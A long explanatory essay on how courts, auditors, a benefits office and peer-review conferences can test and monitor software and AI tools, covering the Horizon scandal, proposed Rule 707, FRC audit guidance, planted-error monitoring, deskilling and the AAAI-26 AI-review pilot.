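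Prosecutors did not have to prove that Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, worked. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required them to show that a computer was operating properly before they could use a document it produced. The requirement became a nuisance as computer evidence became more common. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, said that the section served "no useful purpose", according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a briefing note on the security researchers' blog Bentham's Gaze. Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, as New Law Journal's *Computer evidence under scrutiny* (2025) explains.

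The Law Commission had foreseen the difficulty and asked how a defendant could produce such evidence "without any knowledge of the working of the machine". It answered that courts would ask for very little from someone who couldn't be expected to produce more, and most of the people it consulted agreed that this would be fair.

In practice, the subpostmasters could not meet even that burden. A subpostmaster could say that the figure on the screen was wrong, but not why. The Post Office and Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, held the records of known errors. Bentham's Gaze points out that a bug can look like normal behaviour, and that someone outside the organisation usually doesn't know which documents would reveal it. An outsider therefore needs the records to show that there is a fault, but can't justify asking for them without signs of one.

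Branch operators fared no better in the civil courts. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the Post Office's helpline 91 times about shortfalls he couldn't explain. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He could not afford a lawyer, and in 2007 the judge held that his signed accounts bound him unless he could show they were wrong. He lost, became liable for £321,000 of the Post Office's costs, and went bankrupt.

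Exposing the faults took a joint lawsuit by 555 claimants. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that software errors could have caused shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money fighting the case, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The Court of Appeal then began to quash convictions, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute. The police are still investigating.

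The presumption doesn't explain everything. In 2021 the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew, and a prosecutor who withholds evidence can defeat most rules. Section 69 might not have saved the subpostmasters either. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted the word of a store detective, who had no technical expertise, that a shop's tills were working. Someone from the Post Office might have said the same of Horizon. But the burden of proof decides who loses when nobody in court knows whether the system worked. Under section 69 that was the prosecution, and under the presumption it was the subpostmaster. (The NeurIPS chairs also put the burden on the accused when they asked authors to prove that they had followed the policy on AI, but those authors at least possessed their own drafts.)

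### Reform in England and Wales

On 21 January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). As of September 2026 the ministry still listed the call as closed and had apparently not announced an outcome.

Campaigners also tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) supported an amendment that would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence in criminal cases. When the House of Lords returned to the issue on 10 March 2026, speakers expected the government to offer a change to the Criminal Procedure Rules that would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron called this a "quick fix" and asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system. The bill has since become law, and the presumption seems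 to have survived. Meanwhile, the first Capture case has gone to the Court of Appeal, where the Post Office is opposing it. The woman convicted has died, and Lord Beamish told the House that her elderly husband now has to wait.

There is a good argument for keeping some presumption. Courts routinely use computer records, including phone messages in rape cases and bank statements in fraud cases, and hardly anyone disputes most of them. If the prosecution had to call an engineer to vouch for every phone, trials would take longer, and victims and defendants would wait longer for them. The Morning Star notes that the ministry warned of this when it opened the call for evidence. A wealthy defendant could also demand proof about every system just to exhaust the other side.

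Bentham's Gaze proposes a compromise that Paul Marshall and others had recommended. It applies only if a party challenges computer evidence on reasonable grounds and the evidence matters to the result. The party relying on the computer must then search for and disclose records of known bugs, audits of the system and evidence that its operators control changes properly. If the records reveal a problem or are inadequate, a fuller examination follows. The proposers say that any professionally run system already has such records, so producing them costs little. That is probably true of a bank but less so of a corner shop with an old till. Still, an organisation that can't produce a list of known errors shouldn't be using the system to accuse people of theft. Much would depend on what counts as reasonable grounds, because a subpostmaster who had to identify the bug first would be no better off.

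Software is also starting to influence which records a defendant receives. Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process* describes government plans for police to use AI nationally by 2027 to sort and summarise evidence. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* objects that prosecutors would then depend on technology with built-in choices they did not make and may not fully understand. In future, a defendant who asks for a program's error records may receive only those selected by other software.

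Another way to limit the burden is to vary the strength of the presumption by type of system. A court could accept a thermometer reading without further proof, ask for basic records about an accounting system, and demand test results for software that draws conclusions about a person. But Horizon was ordinary accounting software, so a scheme that kept its strictest demands for novel or complicated technology might have let its evidence through. It would be safer for courts to also consider what the evidence is meant to prove. A till receipt needs little support when it shows that a customer was in the shop, but much more when it is the only evidence that the cashier stole.

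### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. In August 2025 the judiciary published for comment a new Rule 707, which would extend these requirements to some evidence produced by machines. According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), the rule would apply to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that Rule 702 would cover if it came from a witness.

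The proposal was meant to close a loophole for parties who submit a program's output without an expert. In a New York case, *Matter of Weber*, an expert had checked his calculation of damages with Microsoft Copilot but could not remember what he had asked it or say how it worked. The court put the same question to Copilot repeatedly and got a different figure each time. It found no evidence that the tool was reliable and did not trust the expert's figures. A memorandum prepared for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts these rules, argues that a party should also have to prove a program reliable when no expert presents its output. The current rules are less clear about this. The committee's example is facial recognition evidence from a witness who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

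Many of the more than 70 written comments objected to the rule's wording. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, includes a computer printout. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice worried that the rule would affect location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Other critics said that only rich litigants could afford the necessary experts, or that opponents would use the rule to cause delay. Some commenters saw no existing problem to solve, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that such evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases.

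Some critics also worried that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports. She suggested the narrower term "computer-generated conclusions". Her term seems better because it distinguishes a camera that records a face from a program that identifies it.

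On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and instead revised the text for further study (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The new draft keeps the four requirements but applies only to artificial intelligence. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. A party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

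The revision solves the problem of the printout but creates another by defining artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Horizon kept accounts, so its shortfall figures would probably fall outside the rule.

The preference for an explanation is also debatable. A law review article in the committee's papers quotes the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather trust an aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has completed 100 flights but comes with no explanation. An expert can describe a program's design fluently without knowing how often it is wrong, so independent test results should count for at least as much. But an expert has an advantage over a table of error rates, because a lawyer can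 cross-examine the expert about whether the test cases resembled the defendant's case.

The committee held expert panels in Boston on 15 October 2026. Speakers struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), and the committee appeared split. In early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario has gone further. Its civil rules committee has sent the province's attorney general a proposal that would make parties disclose the AI system behind their evidence, the prompts they gave it and how it was trained, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

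A benefits office can accept the burden of proof without waiting for a court to impose it. When the cleaner says the wages aren't hers, the office should have to show that they are, using the employer's own records rather than the software's match. It should also tell her the software's known faults and its error rate for people with common names. If the office can't produce these, it should restore her payments.

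## What must be watched once the tool is in use?

The benefits office must give the cleaner current error rates, because the software, the claims or the officers may have changed since a test done two years ago. Financial audit shows what can happen when institutions test their tools before use and measure little afterwards. Auditors check a company's accounts and sign an opinion that investors rely on, and a regulator can punish auditors for poor work.

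### Six audit firms and their tools

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors in the United Kingdom. Its *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve and maintain their "automated tools and techniques". Auditors use these programs to assess risks or gather evidence, for example by searching every entry in a company's ledger for signs of fraud. The FRC read the firms' policies and looked at a small sample of tools, but much of its evidence was what the firms said about themselves. It published the review in June 2025, and the findings describe the firms' practice in 2024.

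All six firms had a process for certifying tools before auditors used them. Certification might involve comparing a tool's output with the expected output or reviewing its code. Some firms had no written policy for this. Only two recorded a tool's limitations on the certification form, while the others relied on training and guidance to explain them. Most put every centrally approved tool through the same process whatever its risk, although under the aviation and car standards some tools would need more proof than others.

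None of the firms formally measured a tool's effect on audit quality once it was in use. They mostly counted how many audit teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences. One firm also compared usage with targets. Usage can rise while a tool gets worse, and a target may encourage teams to use it on audits where it doesn't fit.

Some firms had never certified certain older tools, because auditors were already using them when the certification process began. The firms said that they had tested these tools at the time, though perhaps with less formal records. If a firm doesn't know how well a tool worked when it was new, later monitoring can't show whether it has got worse.

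Most firms recertified a tool, meaning they repeated its formal approval, only when it changed. They generally had no formal way of deciding which changes required this, and typically relied on the tool's "owner", a member of staff responsible for it, to notice them. Two firms asked owners to confirm each year whether anything significant had happened. One required recertification at least every three years, which the FRC welcomed as a backstop for tools that rarely change. An owner normally helps to approve changes to the software, so she will know about a new version, but she is much less likely to know that several clients have started recording their revenue differently.

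### Why audit quality is hard to measure

Emily Jefferis, KPMG's head of audit quality in Britain, called the effect of AI on audit quality "a subjective matter", according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025). She had a point, because a careless audit of sound accounts ends in the same clean opinion as a careful one, and errors in unsound accounts may be discovered years later or never. Auditors also use several procedures to cover the same risk, so even when an audit is known to have failed, it can be hard to say what one tool contributed.

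The regulator's own inspections are the most obvious measure. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that inspectors examined 116 audits and judged 79% of them good or in need of only limited improvements, the same share as the year before. The number needing significant improvements fell from ten to three. Dean Beale, who runs the Centre for Public Interest Audit, a research group for large audit firms, said of the results that good processes "do not automatically guarantee high-quality work on every file" (Umesh, *FRC’s latest audit quality review suggests consolidation, says CPIA*, 2026).

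A firm receives too few inspection grades to judge a tool by them. The FRC inspected 103 audits at the six largest firms, or about 17 at each. Suppose a tool raises the share of good audits from 80% to 90%, a large improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a firm would need about 200 inspected audits that used the tool and 200 that did not. At 17 inspections a year, that would take more than 20 years. The two groups would also differ in other ways, since teams tend to use new software on clients with tidy data.

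A firm can learn more from narrower measures. Inspectors often look at journals testing, the search for suspicious ledger entries, and firms already use software for it. The firm could count the faults that its own reviewers and the FRC find in journals testing alone, and compare the counts for similar clients with and without the tool. Firms already investigate the causes when an audit goes badly, and each time they could record whether the tool missed the problem, the team misread its output or nobody ran it. These records would reveal patterns, but only among discovered failures.

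Errors that surface after the auditor has signed are audit's closest equivalent to the interval cancers in the Swedish screening trial. If a company corrects last year's revenue, the auditor can check whether the tool flagged the transactions behind the error. An audit firm with hundreds of clients would gradually build a list of confirmed misses.

Running a second audit alongside the first gives faster results. The Irish Times' *AI asked 'better questions' than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026) reports that KPMG did this in 2026, when more than 100 AI agents audited a company in the FTSE 250 share index while accountants conducted the usual audit. KPMG relied only on the accountants' work. Its head of audit, Cath Burnet, said that the AI went deeper on several matters and sometimes asked better questions. In one area a person had to step in because an agent failed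 to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. KPMG plans to repeat this on up to 20 larger audits, and PwC has run similar tests.

Better questions are welcome but hard to count, so KPMG would do well to count errors too. Suppose the accountants find 12 errors in a set of accounts, the AI finds 10, and 8 are the same. The accountants caught 8 of the AI's 10, which suggests that they catch about 80% of all errors, so the total would be about

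$$\frac{12 \times 10}{8} = 15$$

Together, the two audits found 14 errors, which leaves about one that both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The estimate assumes that the two audits miss errors independently. If both tend to miss the same difficult errors, more remain than the estimate suggests.

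### The guidance on generative and agentic AI

When the FRC did its review, the firms were using generative AI for chatbots and similar aids, but not yet for gathering audit evidence. They accepted that their certification processes might not cover the risks of AI. In March 2026 the FRC issued guidance on generative and agentic AI, which it described as the first from any audit regulator and not a response to faults it had found (announced in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026).

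The FRC divides the risks to audit quality into three kinds. First, the tool's output may be deficient, as when text from a language model includes a made-up fact or omits an important clause. Second, people may misuse correct output. In the FRC's example, a tool finds and summarises the leases in a company's contracts, and an auditor overlooks other obligations by mistaking this for a summary of the whole contracts. Third, the firm's method may fall short of auditing standards even though the tool works and the staff follow their instructions, as when a firm treats a rough score for every contract as stronger evidence than it is.

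Each of these problems needs a different kind of monitoring. Test cases with known answers can reveal deficient output. To find misuse, somebody has to read finished audit files to see what the auditors did with the output. If the method overstates what the tool can do, the tool can pass every test while auditors collect too little evidence, so people who didn't write the method should review it.

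The guidance suggests that firms monitor the quality and consistency of a tool's output, its patterns of failure and its effect on audit quality, but it lets them choose the measures. It also notes that when a firm first releases a tool to a few teams, those teams often carry out the ordinary procedures in full as well. Comparing the two takes the least extra work at this stage, because both results already exist for the same company.

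Monitoring matters most where nobody routinely checks a tool's output. In one of the guidance's worked examples, a language model reads a company's sales contracts, picks out terms that make revenue harder to account for, such as refunds and bonuses, and scores each contract. Auditors then test the contracts that score above a threshold. Because nobody routinely checks whether the scores are right, the FRC says, performance in testing is "a good proxy" for performance in use. This is true only while the model and the contracts stay like the ones in the test. The FRC tells auditors to stay alert, while they test the high-scoring contracts, for signs that those below the threshold are riskier than expected.

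Auditors could read some of the contracts the tool scored low. Ten such contracts from one audit would prove very little, but a firm that did this on 300 audits would have 3,000. If all were sound, the rule of three would put the rate of missed problems below about 0.1%. That limit would be somewhat higher in practice because contracts from one company resemble each other.

*How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, gives a mixed assessment of the guidance. Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's technology board, wanted more guidance on working with vendors, because most AI tools in audit are features added to products that firms already use. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics, said that smaller firms rely heavily on outside suppliers and lack the specialist teams that the guidance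 assumes.

In its July 2026 review, the FRC said that some firms now use generative AI to perform audit procedures and write up the work, although its inspectors had seen little of this on the audits they examined. It also announced a study of how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI. In September, the FRC's *Audit Thematic Reviews* page still listed the 2025 review first, which suggests the study had not yet been published. Until it is, outsiders cannot tell whether the firms have started to measure how their tools affect audit quality.

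### How the office would notice a worse tool

The benefits office has an easier task than an audit firm, because an officer who reads a claim in full can usually tell whether it is faulty. But suppose the tool's catch rate falls from 85% to 70%, so that it misses 600 of the year's 2,000 faulty claims instead of 300. The officers would have little reason to suspect a problem. The tool would flag about 117 real errors a month instead of 142, but the same would happen if claimants made fewer mistakes, and a manager might well report the drop as an improvement.

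The random sample of passed claims should reveal the change eventually. The office can spare 3,400 checks a year, or about 280 a month. If it stretches this to 300, a month's sample would contain one faulty claim on average at the old catch rate and two at the new one. A single month with two would be weak evidence of a change, since about one month in four would have two or more even at the old rate. Over a full year the sample would contain about 23 faulty claims instead of 12. The office would probably notice that, but by then it would have missed 300 more faulty claims than it expected.

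Planted errors work much faster. Each month, someone puts 50 files with known faults into the stream of claims before the tool scores it. At a catch rate of 85% the tool should flag 42 or 43 of them, and at 70% only 35. Chance alone would make the monthly figure vary, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{50 \times 0.85 \times 0.15} \approx 2.5$$

so the drop is about three standard deviations.

The office needs to decide in advance which result will count as an alarm. This table compares a reasonable rule for each method:

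| | 300 passed claims | 50 planted errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected result at a catch rate of 85% | 1 faulty claim | 42 or 43 caught |
| Expected result at a catch rate of 70% | 2 faulty claims | 35 caught |
| Result that raises an alarm | 3 or more | 37 or fewer |
| Chance of a false alarm in a normal month | 7% | 3% |
| Chance of an alarm in the first month after the drop | 30% | 78% |

With planted errors, the office has a 95% chance of an alarm within two months, because every planted file tests whether the tool can catch an error. In the random sample, 298 or 299 of the 300 claims are sound, and sound claims can't be used to measure the catch rate.

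The office doesn't have to stop the tool after one alarm. It could plant another 50 errors the following week, and apply the stopping rule in its authorisation if the result is equally bad.

### The limits of planted errors

People can plant only the errors they think of. If claimants start to send payslips forged with AI and the planted files contain only older kinds of mistakes, the tool could keep catching 43 out of 50 planted errors while missing most of the forgeries. Random sampling is slow, but it is worth continuing because it would eventually turn up some of these forgeries, if officers can recognise them.

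Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones, so the office should use them to detect changes in the tool's performance and rely on the yearly sample to estimate its catch rate. A test built from real errors in old case files, with the names and dates changed, gives a more accurate estimate than one built from invented errors.

Reusing the same 50 files every month makes the results comparable, but a vendor who receives them as part of the office's data might train the next version on them. New files avoid this, but one month's batch may be harder than the last. The office could use 25 reused files and 25 new ones, and look at the two results separately.

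Planted faults also can't show a rise in false alarms. A tool that began to flag every claim would catch all 50. Officers would notice that because they would have far too many files, but to detect a smaller rise, the office should also plant some sound claims of the kind that confuse the software, such as those from people who share a name. Someone has to withdraw every planted file before the office pays an imaginary claimant or includes one in its statistics.

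The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) describes an imaginary audit firm that tests its tool for finding suspicious ledger entries on a mixture of real and invented data. The firm could repeat such a test every month while the tool is in use. It can't add false entries to a client's live ledger, so it could add them to a copy of last year's, where it already knows a good deal about what the real entries contain.

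### Drift

Drift is a change over time in the tool, its inputs or its use that makes earlier test results unreliable. Inputs can drift even when the software hasn't changed. The benefits office might redesign its claim form, a large local employer might change its payslips, or parliament might extend the benefit to students. Any of these changes would give the tool claims unlike those it was tested on.

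The ledger tool in the FRC's example has a similar weakness. It flags entries that are unusual compared with the rest of the ledger, so it may miss an improper entry that someone makes every week. The imaginary firm therefore combines it with fixed rules that look for particular suspicious patterns. The example also shows how people can notice a fault while following up flags. The tool flags some entries because their amounts are uncommon for their description. The auditors find that the amounts are right, then check the unflagged entries with the same description and discover that those are the ones someone described incorrectly. They would have missed this if they had only cleared each flag.

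People may also start using a tool for a purpose nobody approved, even if the software works as well as before. An officer who was supposed to treat the tool's score as a reason to read a file may start to treat it as a reason to delay payment. In audit, a tool bought to check a client's accounts can also produce advice the client would like to have. Umesh reported in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* (2026) that the FRC warned in November 2026 that passing on such advice can threaten an auditor's independence, especially if the work behind it was not part of the audit.

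### Vendor updates

An office that rents its software may not learn when the tool changes, even though changes to the tool itself should be the easiest to notice. The FRC expects an audit file to record the version of the tool and of the AI model inside it, unless the firm's systems allow only the latest approved version. When a supplier updates its product continuously without version numbers, as some do, the firm has to document how it makes sure the tool is still suitable. Planted errors are one of the few ways to check this, because they test whichever version is running that day.

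If the vendor does give notice, the office should run the old and new versions on the same stored claims before it switches. Suppose it has 200 claims with known errors, and the old version catches 170. The new one misses 20 of those but catches 5 that the old one missed, so it catches 155. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would happen only about once in 250 tests. If the office had instead tested each version on a separate set of 200 such claims and got the same totals, the difference would have narrowly failed the usual test of significance. Using the same claims for both removes the chance that one version gets harder claims than the other.

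The office should also read the 25 claims on which the versions disagree. If the new version had missed 20 claims that the old one caught, and caught 20 that the old one missed, its catch rate would still be 85%, but all the newly missed claims might be from self-employed people.

The contract has to require notice of updates and let the office keep the old version until it has finished testing the new one. If the office finds a problem after the old version is gone, it can only accept the new version or switch the tool off.

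### When to recertify

The FRC's 2026 guidance lists reasons to recertify a tool, including updates that materially alter its performance, a different use, observed faults, new rules and the passage of time. The benefits office could turn a list like this into fixed duties:

| What happens | What the office does |
|---|---|
| The vendor issues a new version | Runs both versions on the same stored claims |
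| The claim form, the benefit rules or the claimants change | Tests a new sample of the affected claims |
| A manager wants to use the output for something else | Starts a new approval for that use |
| Planted errors or the random sample raise an alarm | Tests again within a week, then applies the stopping rule |
| Twelve months pass | Repeats the whole approval |

The time limit catches slow changes that nobody noticed, but it is a poor substitute for the other rows. If the catch rate fell to 70% just after an approval and the office waited three years for the next one, it would miss 900 more faulty claims than it expected. The official responsible for the tool should not be the only person who can declare that a change matters, because each declaration makes work for her own team. The independent tester who signed the first approval could receive the monthly results and the vendor's notices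 directly.

### Losing the skill to do without the tool

An office can watch its software closely and still lose the ability to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor removes growths called adenomas, some of which would turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Some hospitals now use AI that marks possible growths on the screen.

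Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced such a system. They looked only at examinations that doctors did without it, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. As Sánchez recounts, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences they measured.

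Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers told The Hospitalist, a medical news site, that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, which they took as a sign of a real change in behaviour.

The design can't establish that AI caused the fall. Nobody assigned doctors or centres at random to use the system, and no group carried on without it. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and three months is short enough for the season or the workload to affect the results. The researchers were surprised that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher rates, but chance would produce the same pattern. A centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do less well in the next three, with or without AI.

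Other research doesn't settle the question. Sánchez's review found no other study that measured this loss directly. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found the opposite effect in beginners. Those who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* describes evidence on either effect as scarce. It follows doctors with different amounts of experience prospectively, and counts examinations that find a growth of at least five millimetres. Both findings could be true if AI teaches beginners where to look and lets experienced doctors look less carefully. For now, the Polish result gives institutions a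 reason to measure their staff's unaided performance, but it can't reliably predict how far that performance will fall.

### How a convenient tool becomes the only option

Lost skill is only part of the problem, since offices also lose people. Before the tool arrived, officers could check 10,000 claims a year, and the experienced ones knew that claimants who had changed jobs made the most mistakes. With the tool they check 6,600 flagged claims, and after a few years a manager might cut the posts that seem to be spare. Suppose the officers' ability to spot errors unaided has also fallen by a fifth, as in Poland, though checking claims is a very different task:

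| If the tool were switched off | Before the tool | A few years later |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claims officers could check | 10,000 | 6,600 |
| Errors they would catch in a file | 90% | 71% |
| Faulty claims found by checking people who changed jobs | 720 | about 375 |
| Faulty claims found by random checks | 180 | about 94 |

The tool leads officers to 1,530 faulty claims in both columns. At first that was 810 more than they could find without it, and the office could have decided that the gain wasn't worth the false accusations. Later the gain is about 1,155, or more than 1,400 if the officers who knew about job changes have left. The tool has not improved, but the office would now miss many more faulty claims if it switched the tool off. When the parliamentary committee asks why the office still uses it, "we have no other way" is closer to the truth than when the office bought the tool, because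 of the office's own actions.

Something similar could happen in audit. Firms have traditionally billed clients for large teams of junior accountants, who do the routine work under a few senior staff. According to The Irish Times, KPMG's international body has already negotiated lower fees from its own auditor by arguing that AI will make the work cheaper. Once clients pay only what an audit with AI costs, a firm can't easily afford to go back to doing one without it. It may also run short of senior auditors who learned to recognise a strange ledger entry by reading thousands of ordinary ones. The FRC's 2026 guidance mentions the erosion of human expertise as a risk to the organisation, but sets it aside to focus on the quality of individual audits. That limit is sensible for a technical document, but a firm that has lost the expertise will struggle to supervise any audit properly.

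An office that wants to keep its old procedure as a fallback has to practise it. It could switch the tool off for one week a year and have officers choose and check claims themselves. If they chose at random, they would find about 26 fewer faulty claims that week than they would with the tool. The office would learn whether the old procedure still works, which forms have disappeared and who still knows how to do the job.

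The monthly sample of 300 passed claims also keeps officers in practice, as long as they read each file in full. Officers may start to skim because almost all of these claims are sound. To check for this, the office can plant ten errors in the sample each month and count how many the officers find. Over a year, they would find about 108 of the 120 errors if they still caught 90%, but about 85 if their rate had slipped to 71%.

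A manager looking for savings would first cut the spare checks on the tool. An office that cuts them loses both its best estimate of what the tool misses and the people who could take over if that estimate proved wrong.

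## Has AI earned a place in scientific peer review?

Before a conference or journal publishes a paper, it asks a few researchers in the same field, usually unpaid, to point out errors and recommend whether to accept it. In computer science, conferences publish full papers and often count for as much as journals, and the big AI conferences are running short of experienced reviewers. Kim and colleagues report that submissions to ICML, a machine learning conference, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited a committee of over 28,000 people to handle them, according to Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*.

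The conferences therefore need help. They also have a measurement of how well the human process works, which most institutions lack.

### How consistently people judge papers

In 2014 and again in 2021, the chairs of the NeurIPS conference gave about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report what happened to the 882 papers in the 2021 experiment:

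| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---:|
| Both committees accepted the paper | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted it | 203 |
| Both rejected it | 462 |
| The authors withdrew it after seeing the reviews | 118 |

The committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers. If they had accepted the same share at random, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. The overall rate looks low because both committees rejected most of the papers, but each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The 2014 result was similar, with disagreement on 43 of 166 papers.

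Some of this disagreement is harmless, since many papers could reasonably be accepted or rejected. In other cases, one committee found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

Cortes and Lawrence reanalysed the 2014 data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). After they corrected for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. Higher scores were associated with more citations seven years later among rejected papers, but not among accepted ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, and accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which makes a link between scores and citations harder to detect. Still, Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers but bad at picking out the best ones.

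They also warned against treating consistency as correctness. If two committees both accepted the papers with the most references, they would agree perfectly and choose badly. Giving the same answer every time therefore doesn't show that an AI reviewer judges papers well. Matching one committee's decisions isn't enough either, because another committee would have accepted a substantially different list.

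Human reviewers also miss errors. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. The company GPTZero found at least 100 invented citations in 51 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Each paper should have had at least three reviewers. GPTZero sells a citation checker, so it had a commercial reason to look for invented citations, but anyone can check whether a cited paper exists.

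### The AAAI-26 pilot

For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave one AI review to every paper that entered full review in the main track, 22,977 in all. The review carried a label saying that AI had written it. It contained no score and no recommendation, and it appeared beside at least two human reviews. AAAI did not replace any human reviewer. The system worked as follows:

1. Software converted each PDF into text with readable equations and tables, because the AI model often misread these in the PDF alone.
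2. OpenAI's GPT-5 examined the paper in five stages. It looked at the story (whether the problem and the claimed contribution made sense), the presentation, the evaluations, the correctness of the mathematics and algorithms, and the significance of the work. It could run code to check evaluations and correctness, and search the web for related research.
3. The model combined its findings into a draft review.
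4. It compared the draft with the paper, looking for unsupported claims and missing details, and wrote a final version.
5. A different model screened the reviews for problems such as offensive language or clues to an author's identity, and people inspected the ones it flagged.

The run took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered as a sponsor. Invented references, a common worry with language models, were almost absent. The team checked the 1,356 citations in 100 reviews and found one error, a real paper credited to the wrong venue.

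This was a sensible provisional use. The AI had a narrow role, the old process continued in full, and the AI reviews were labeled as such. But every paper received an AI review, so the conference had no comparison group and can't show whether the reviews led to better decisions. Withholding AI reviews from a random tenth of the papers would have made that comparison possible with no downside.

### What authors and reviewers thought

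AAAI invited authors and committee members to rate both kinds of review on a five-point scale, and received 5,834 responses. AI reviews came out ahead on six of nine criteria and behind on three. Biswas and colleagues give these differences in the average ratings:

| Criterion | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---:|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 points better |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | 0.61 better |
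| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | 0.49 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Making technical errors | 0.22 worse |
| Giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

AI reviews were better at finding technical errors but also more prone to making them, probably because a long review with many criticisms contains more correct ones and more wrong ones. Respondents complained about the length, but their most common criticism was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly.

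The respondents were not a random sample. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) puts the number of authors at 75,000, but only 575 responses came from authors rating an AI review. Those with strong opinions or an interest in AI reviewing were probably more likely to reply. Everyone also knew which review the AI had written. Authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did, perhaps partly because the AI reviews had no scores and so could not directly count against them.

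Even so, the answers help in judging how useful the reviews were. Of those who rated an AI review, 53.9% found the reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% said the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper, and nobody checked whether those changes were for the better.

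### Planted errors in published papers

The team also built a test with planted errors to measure how many a review missed, which opinions about the review can't show. It took 120 papers from the previous year's conference and had a language model insert 783 errors, one at a time. Another model then judged whether each review had identified the error. For comparison, the team had an AI review the same papers with a single prompt instead of separate stages.

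| Kind of planted error | Number | Single prompt caught | Full system caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 63.9% |

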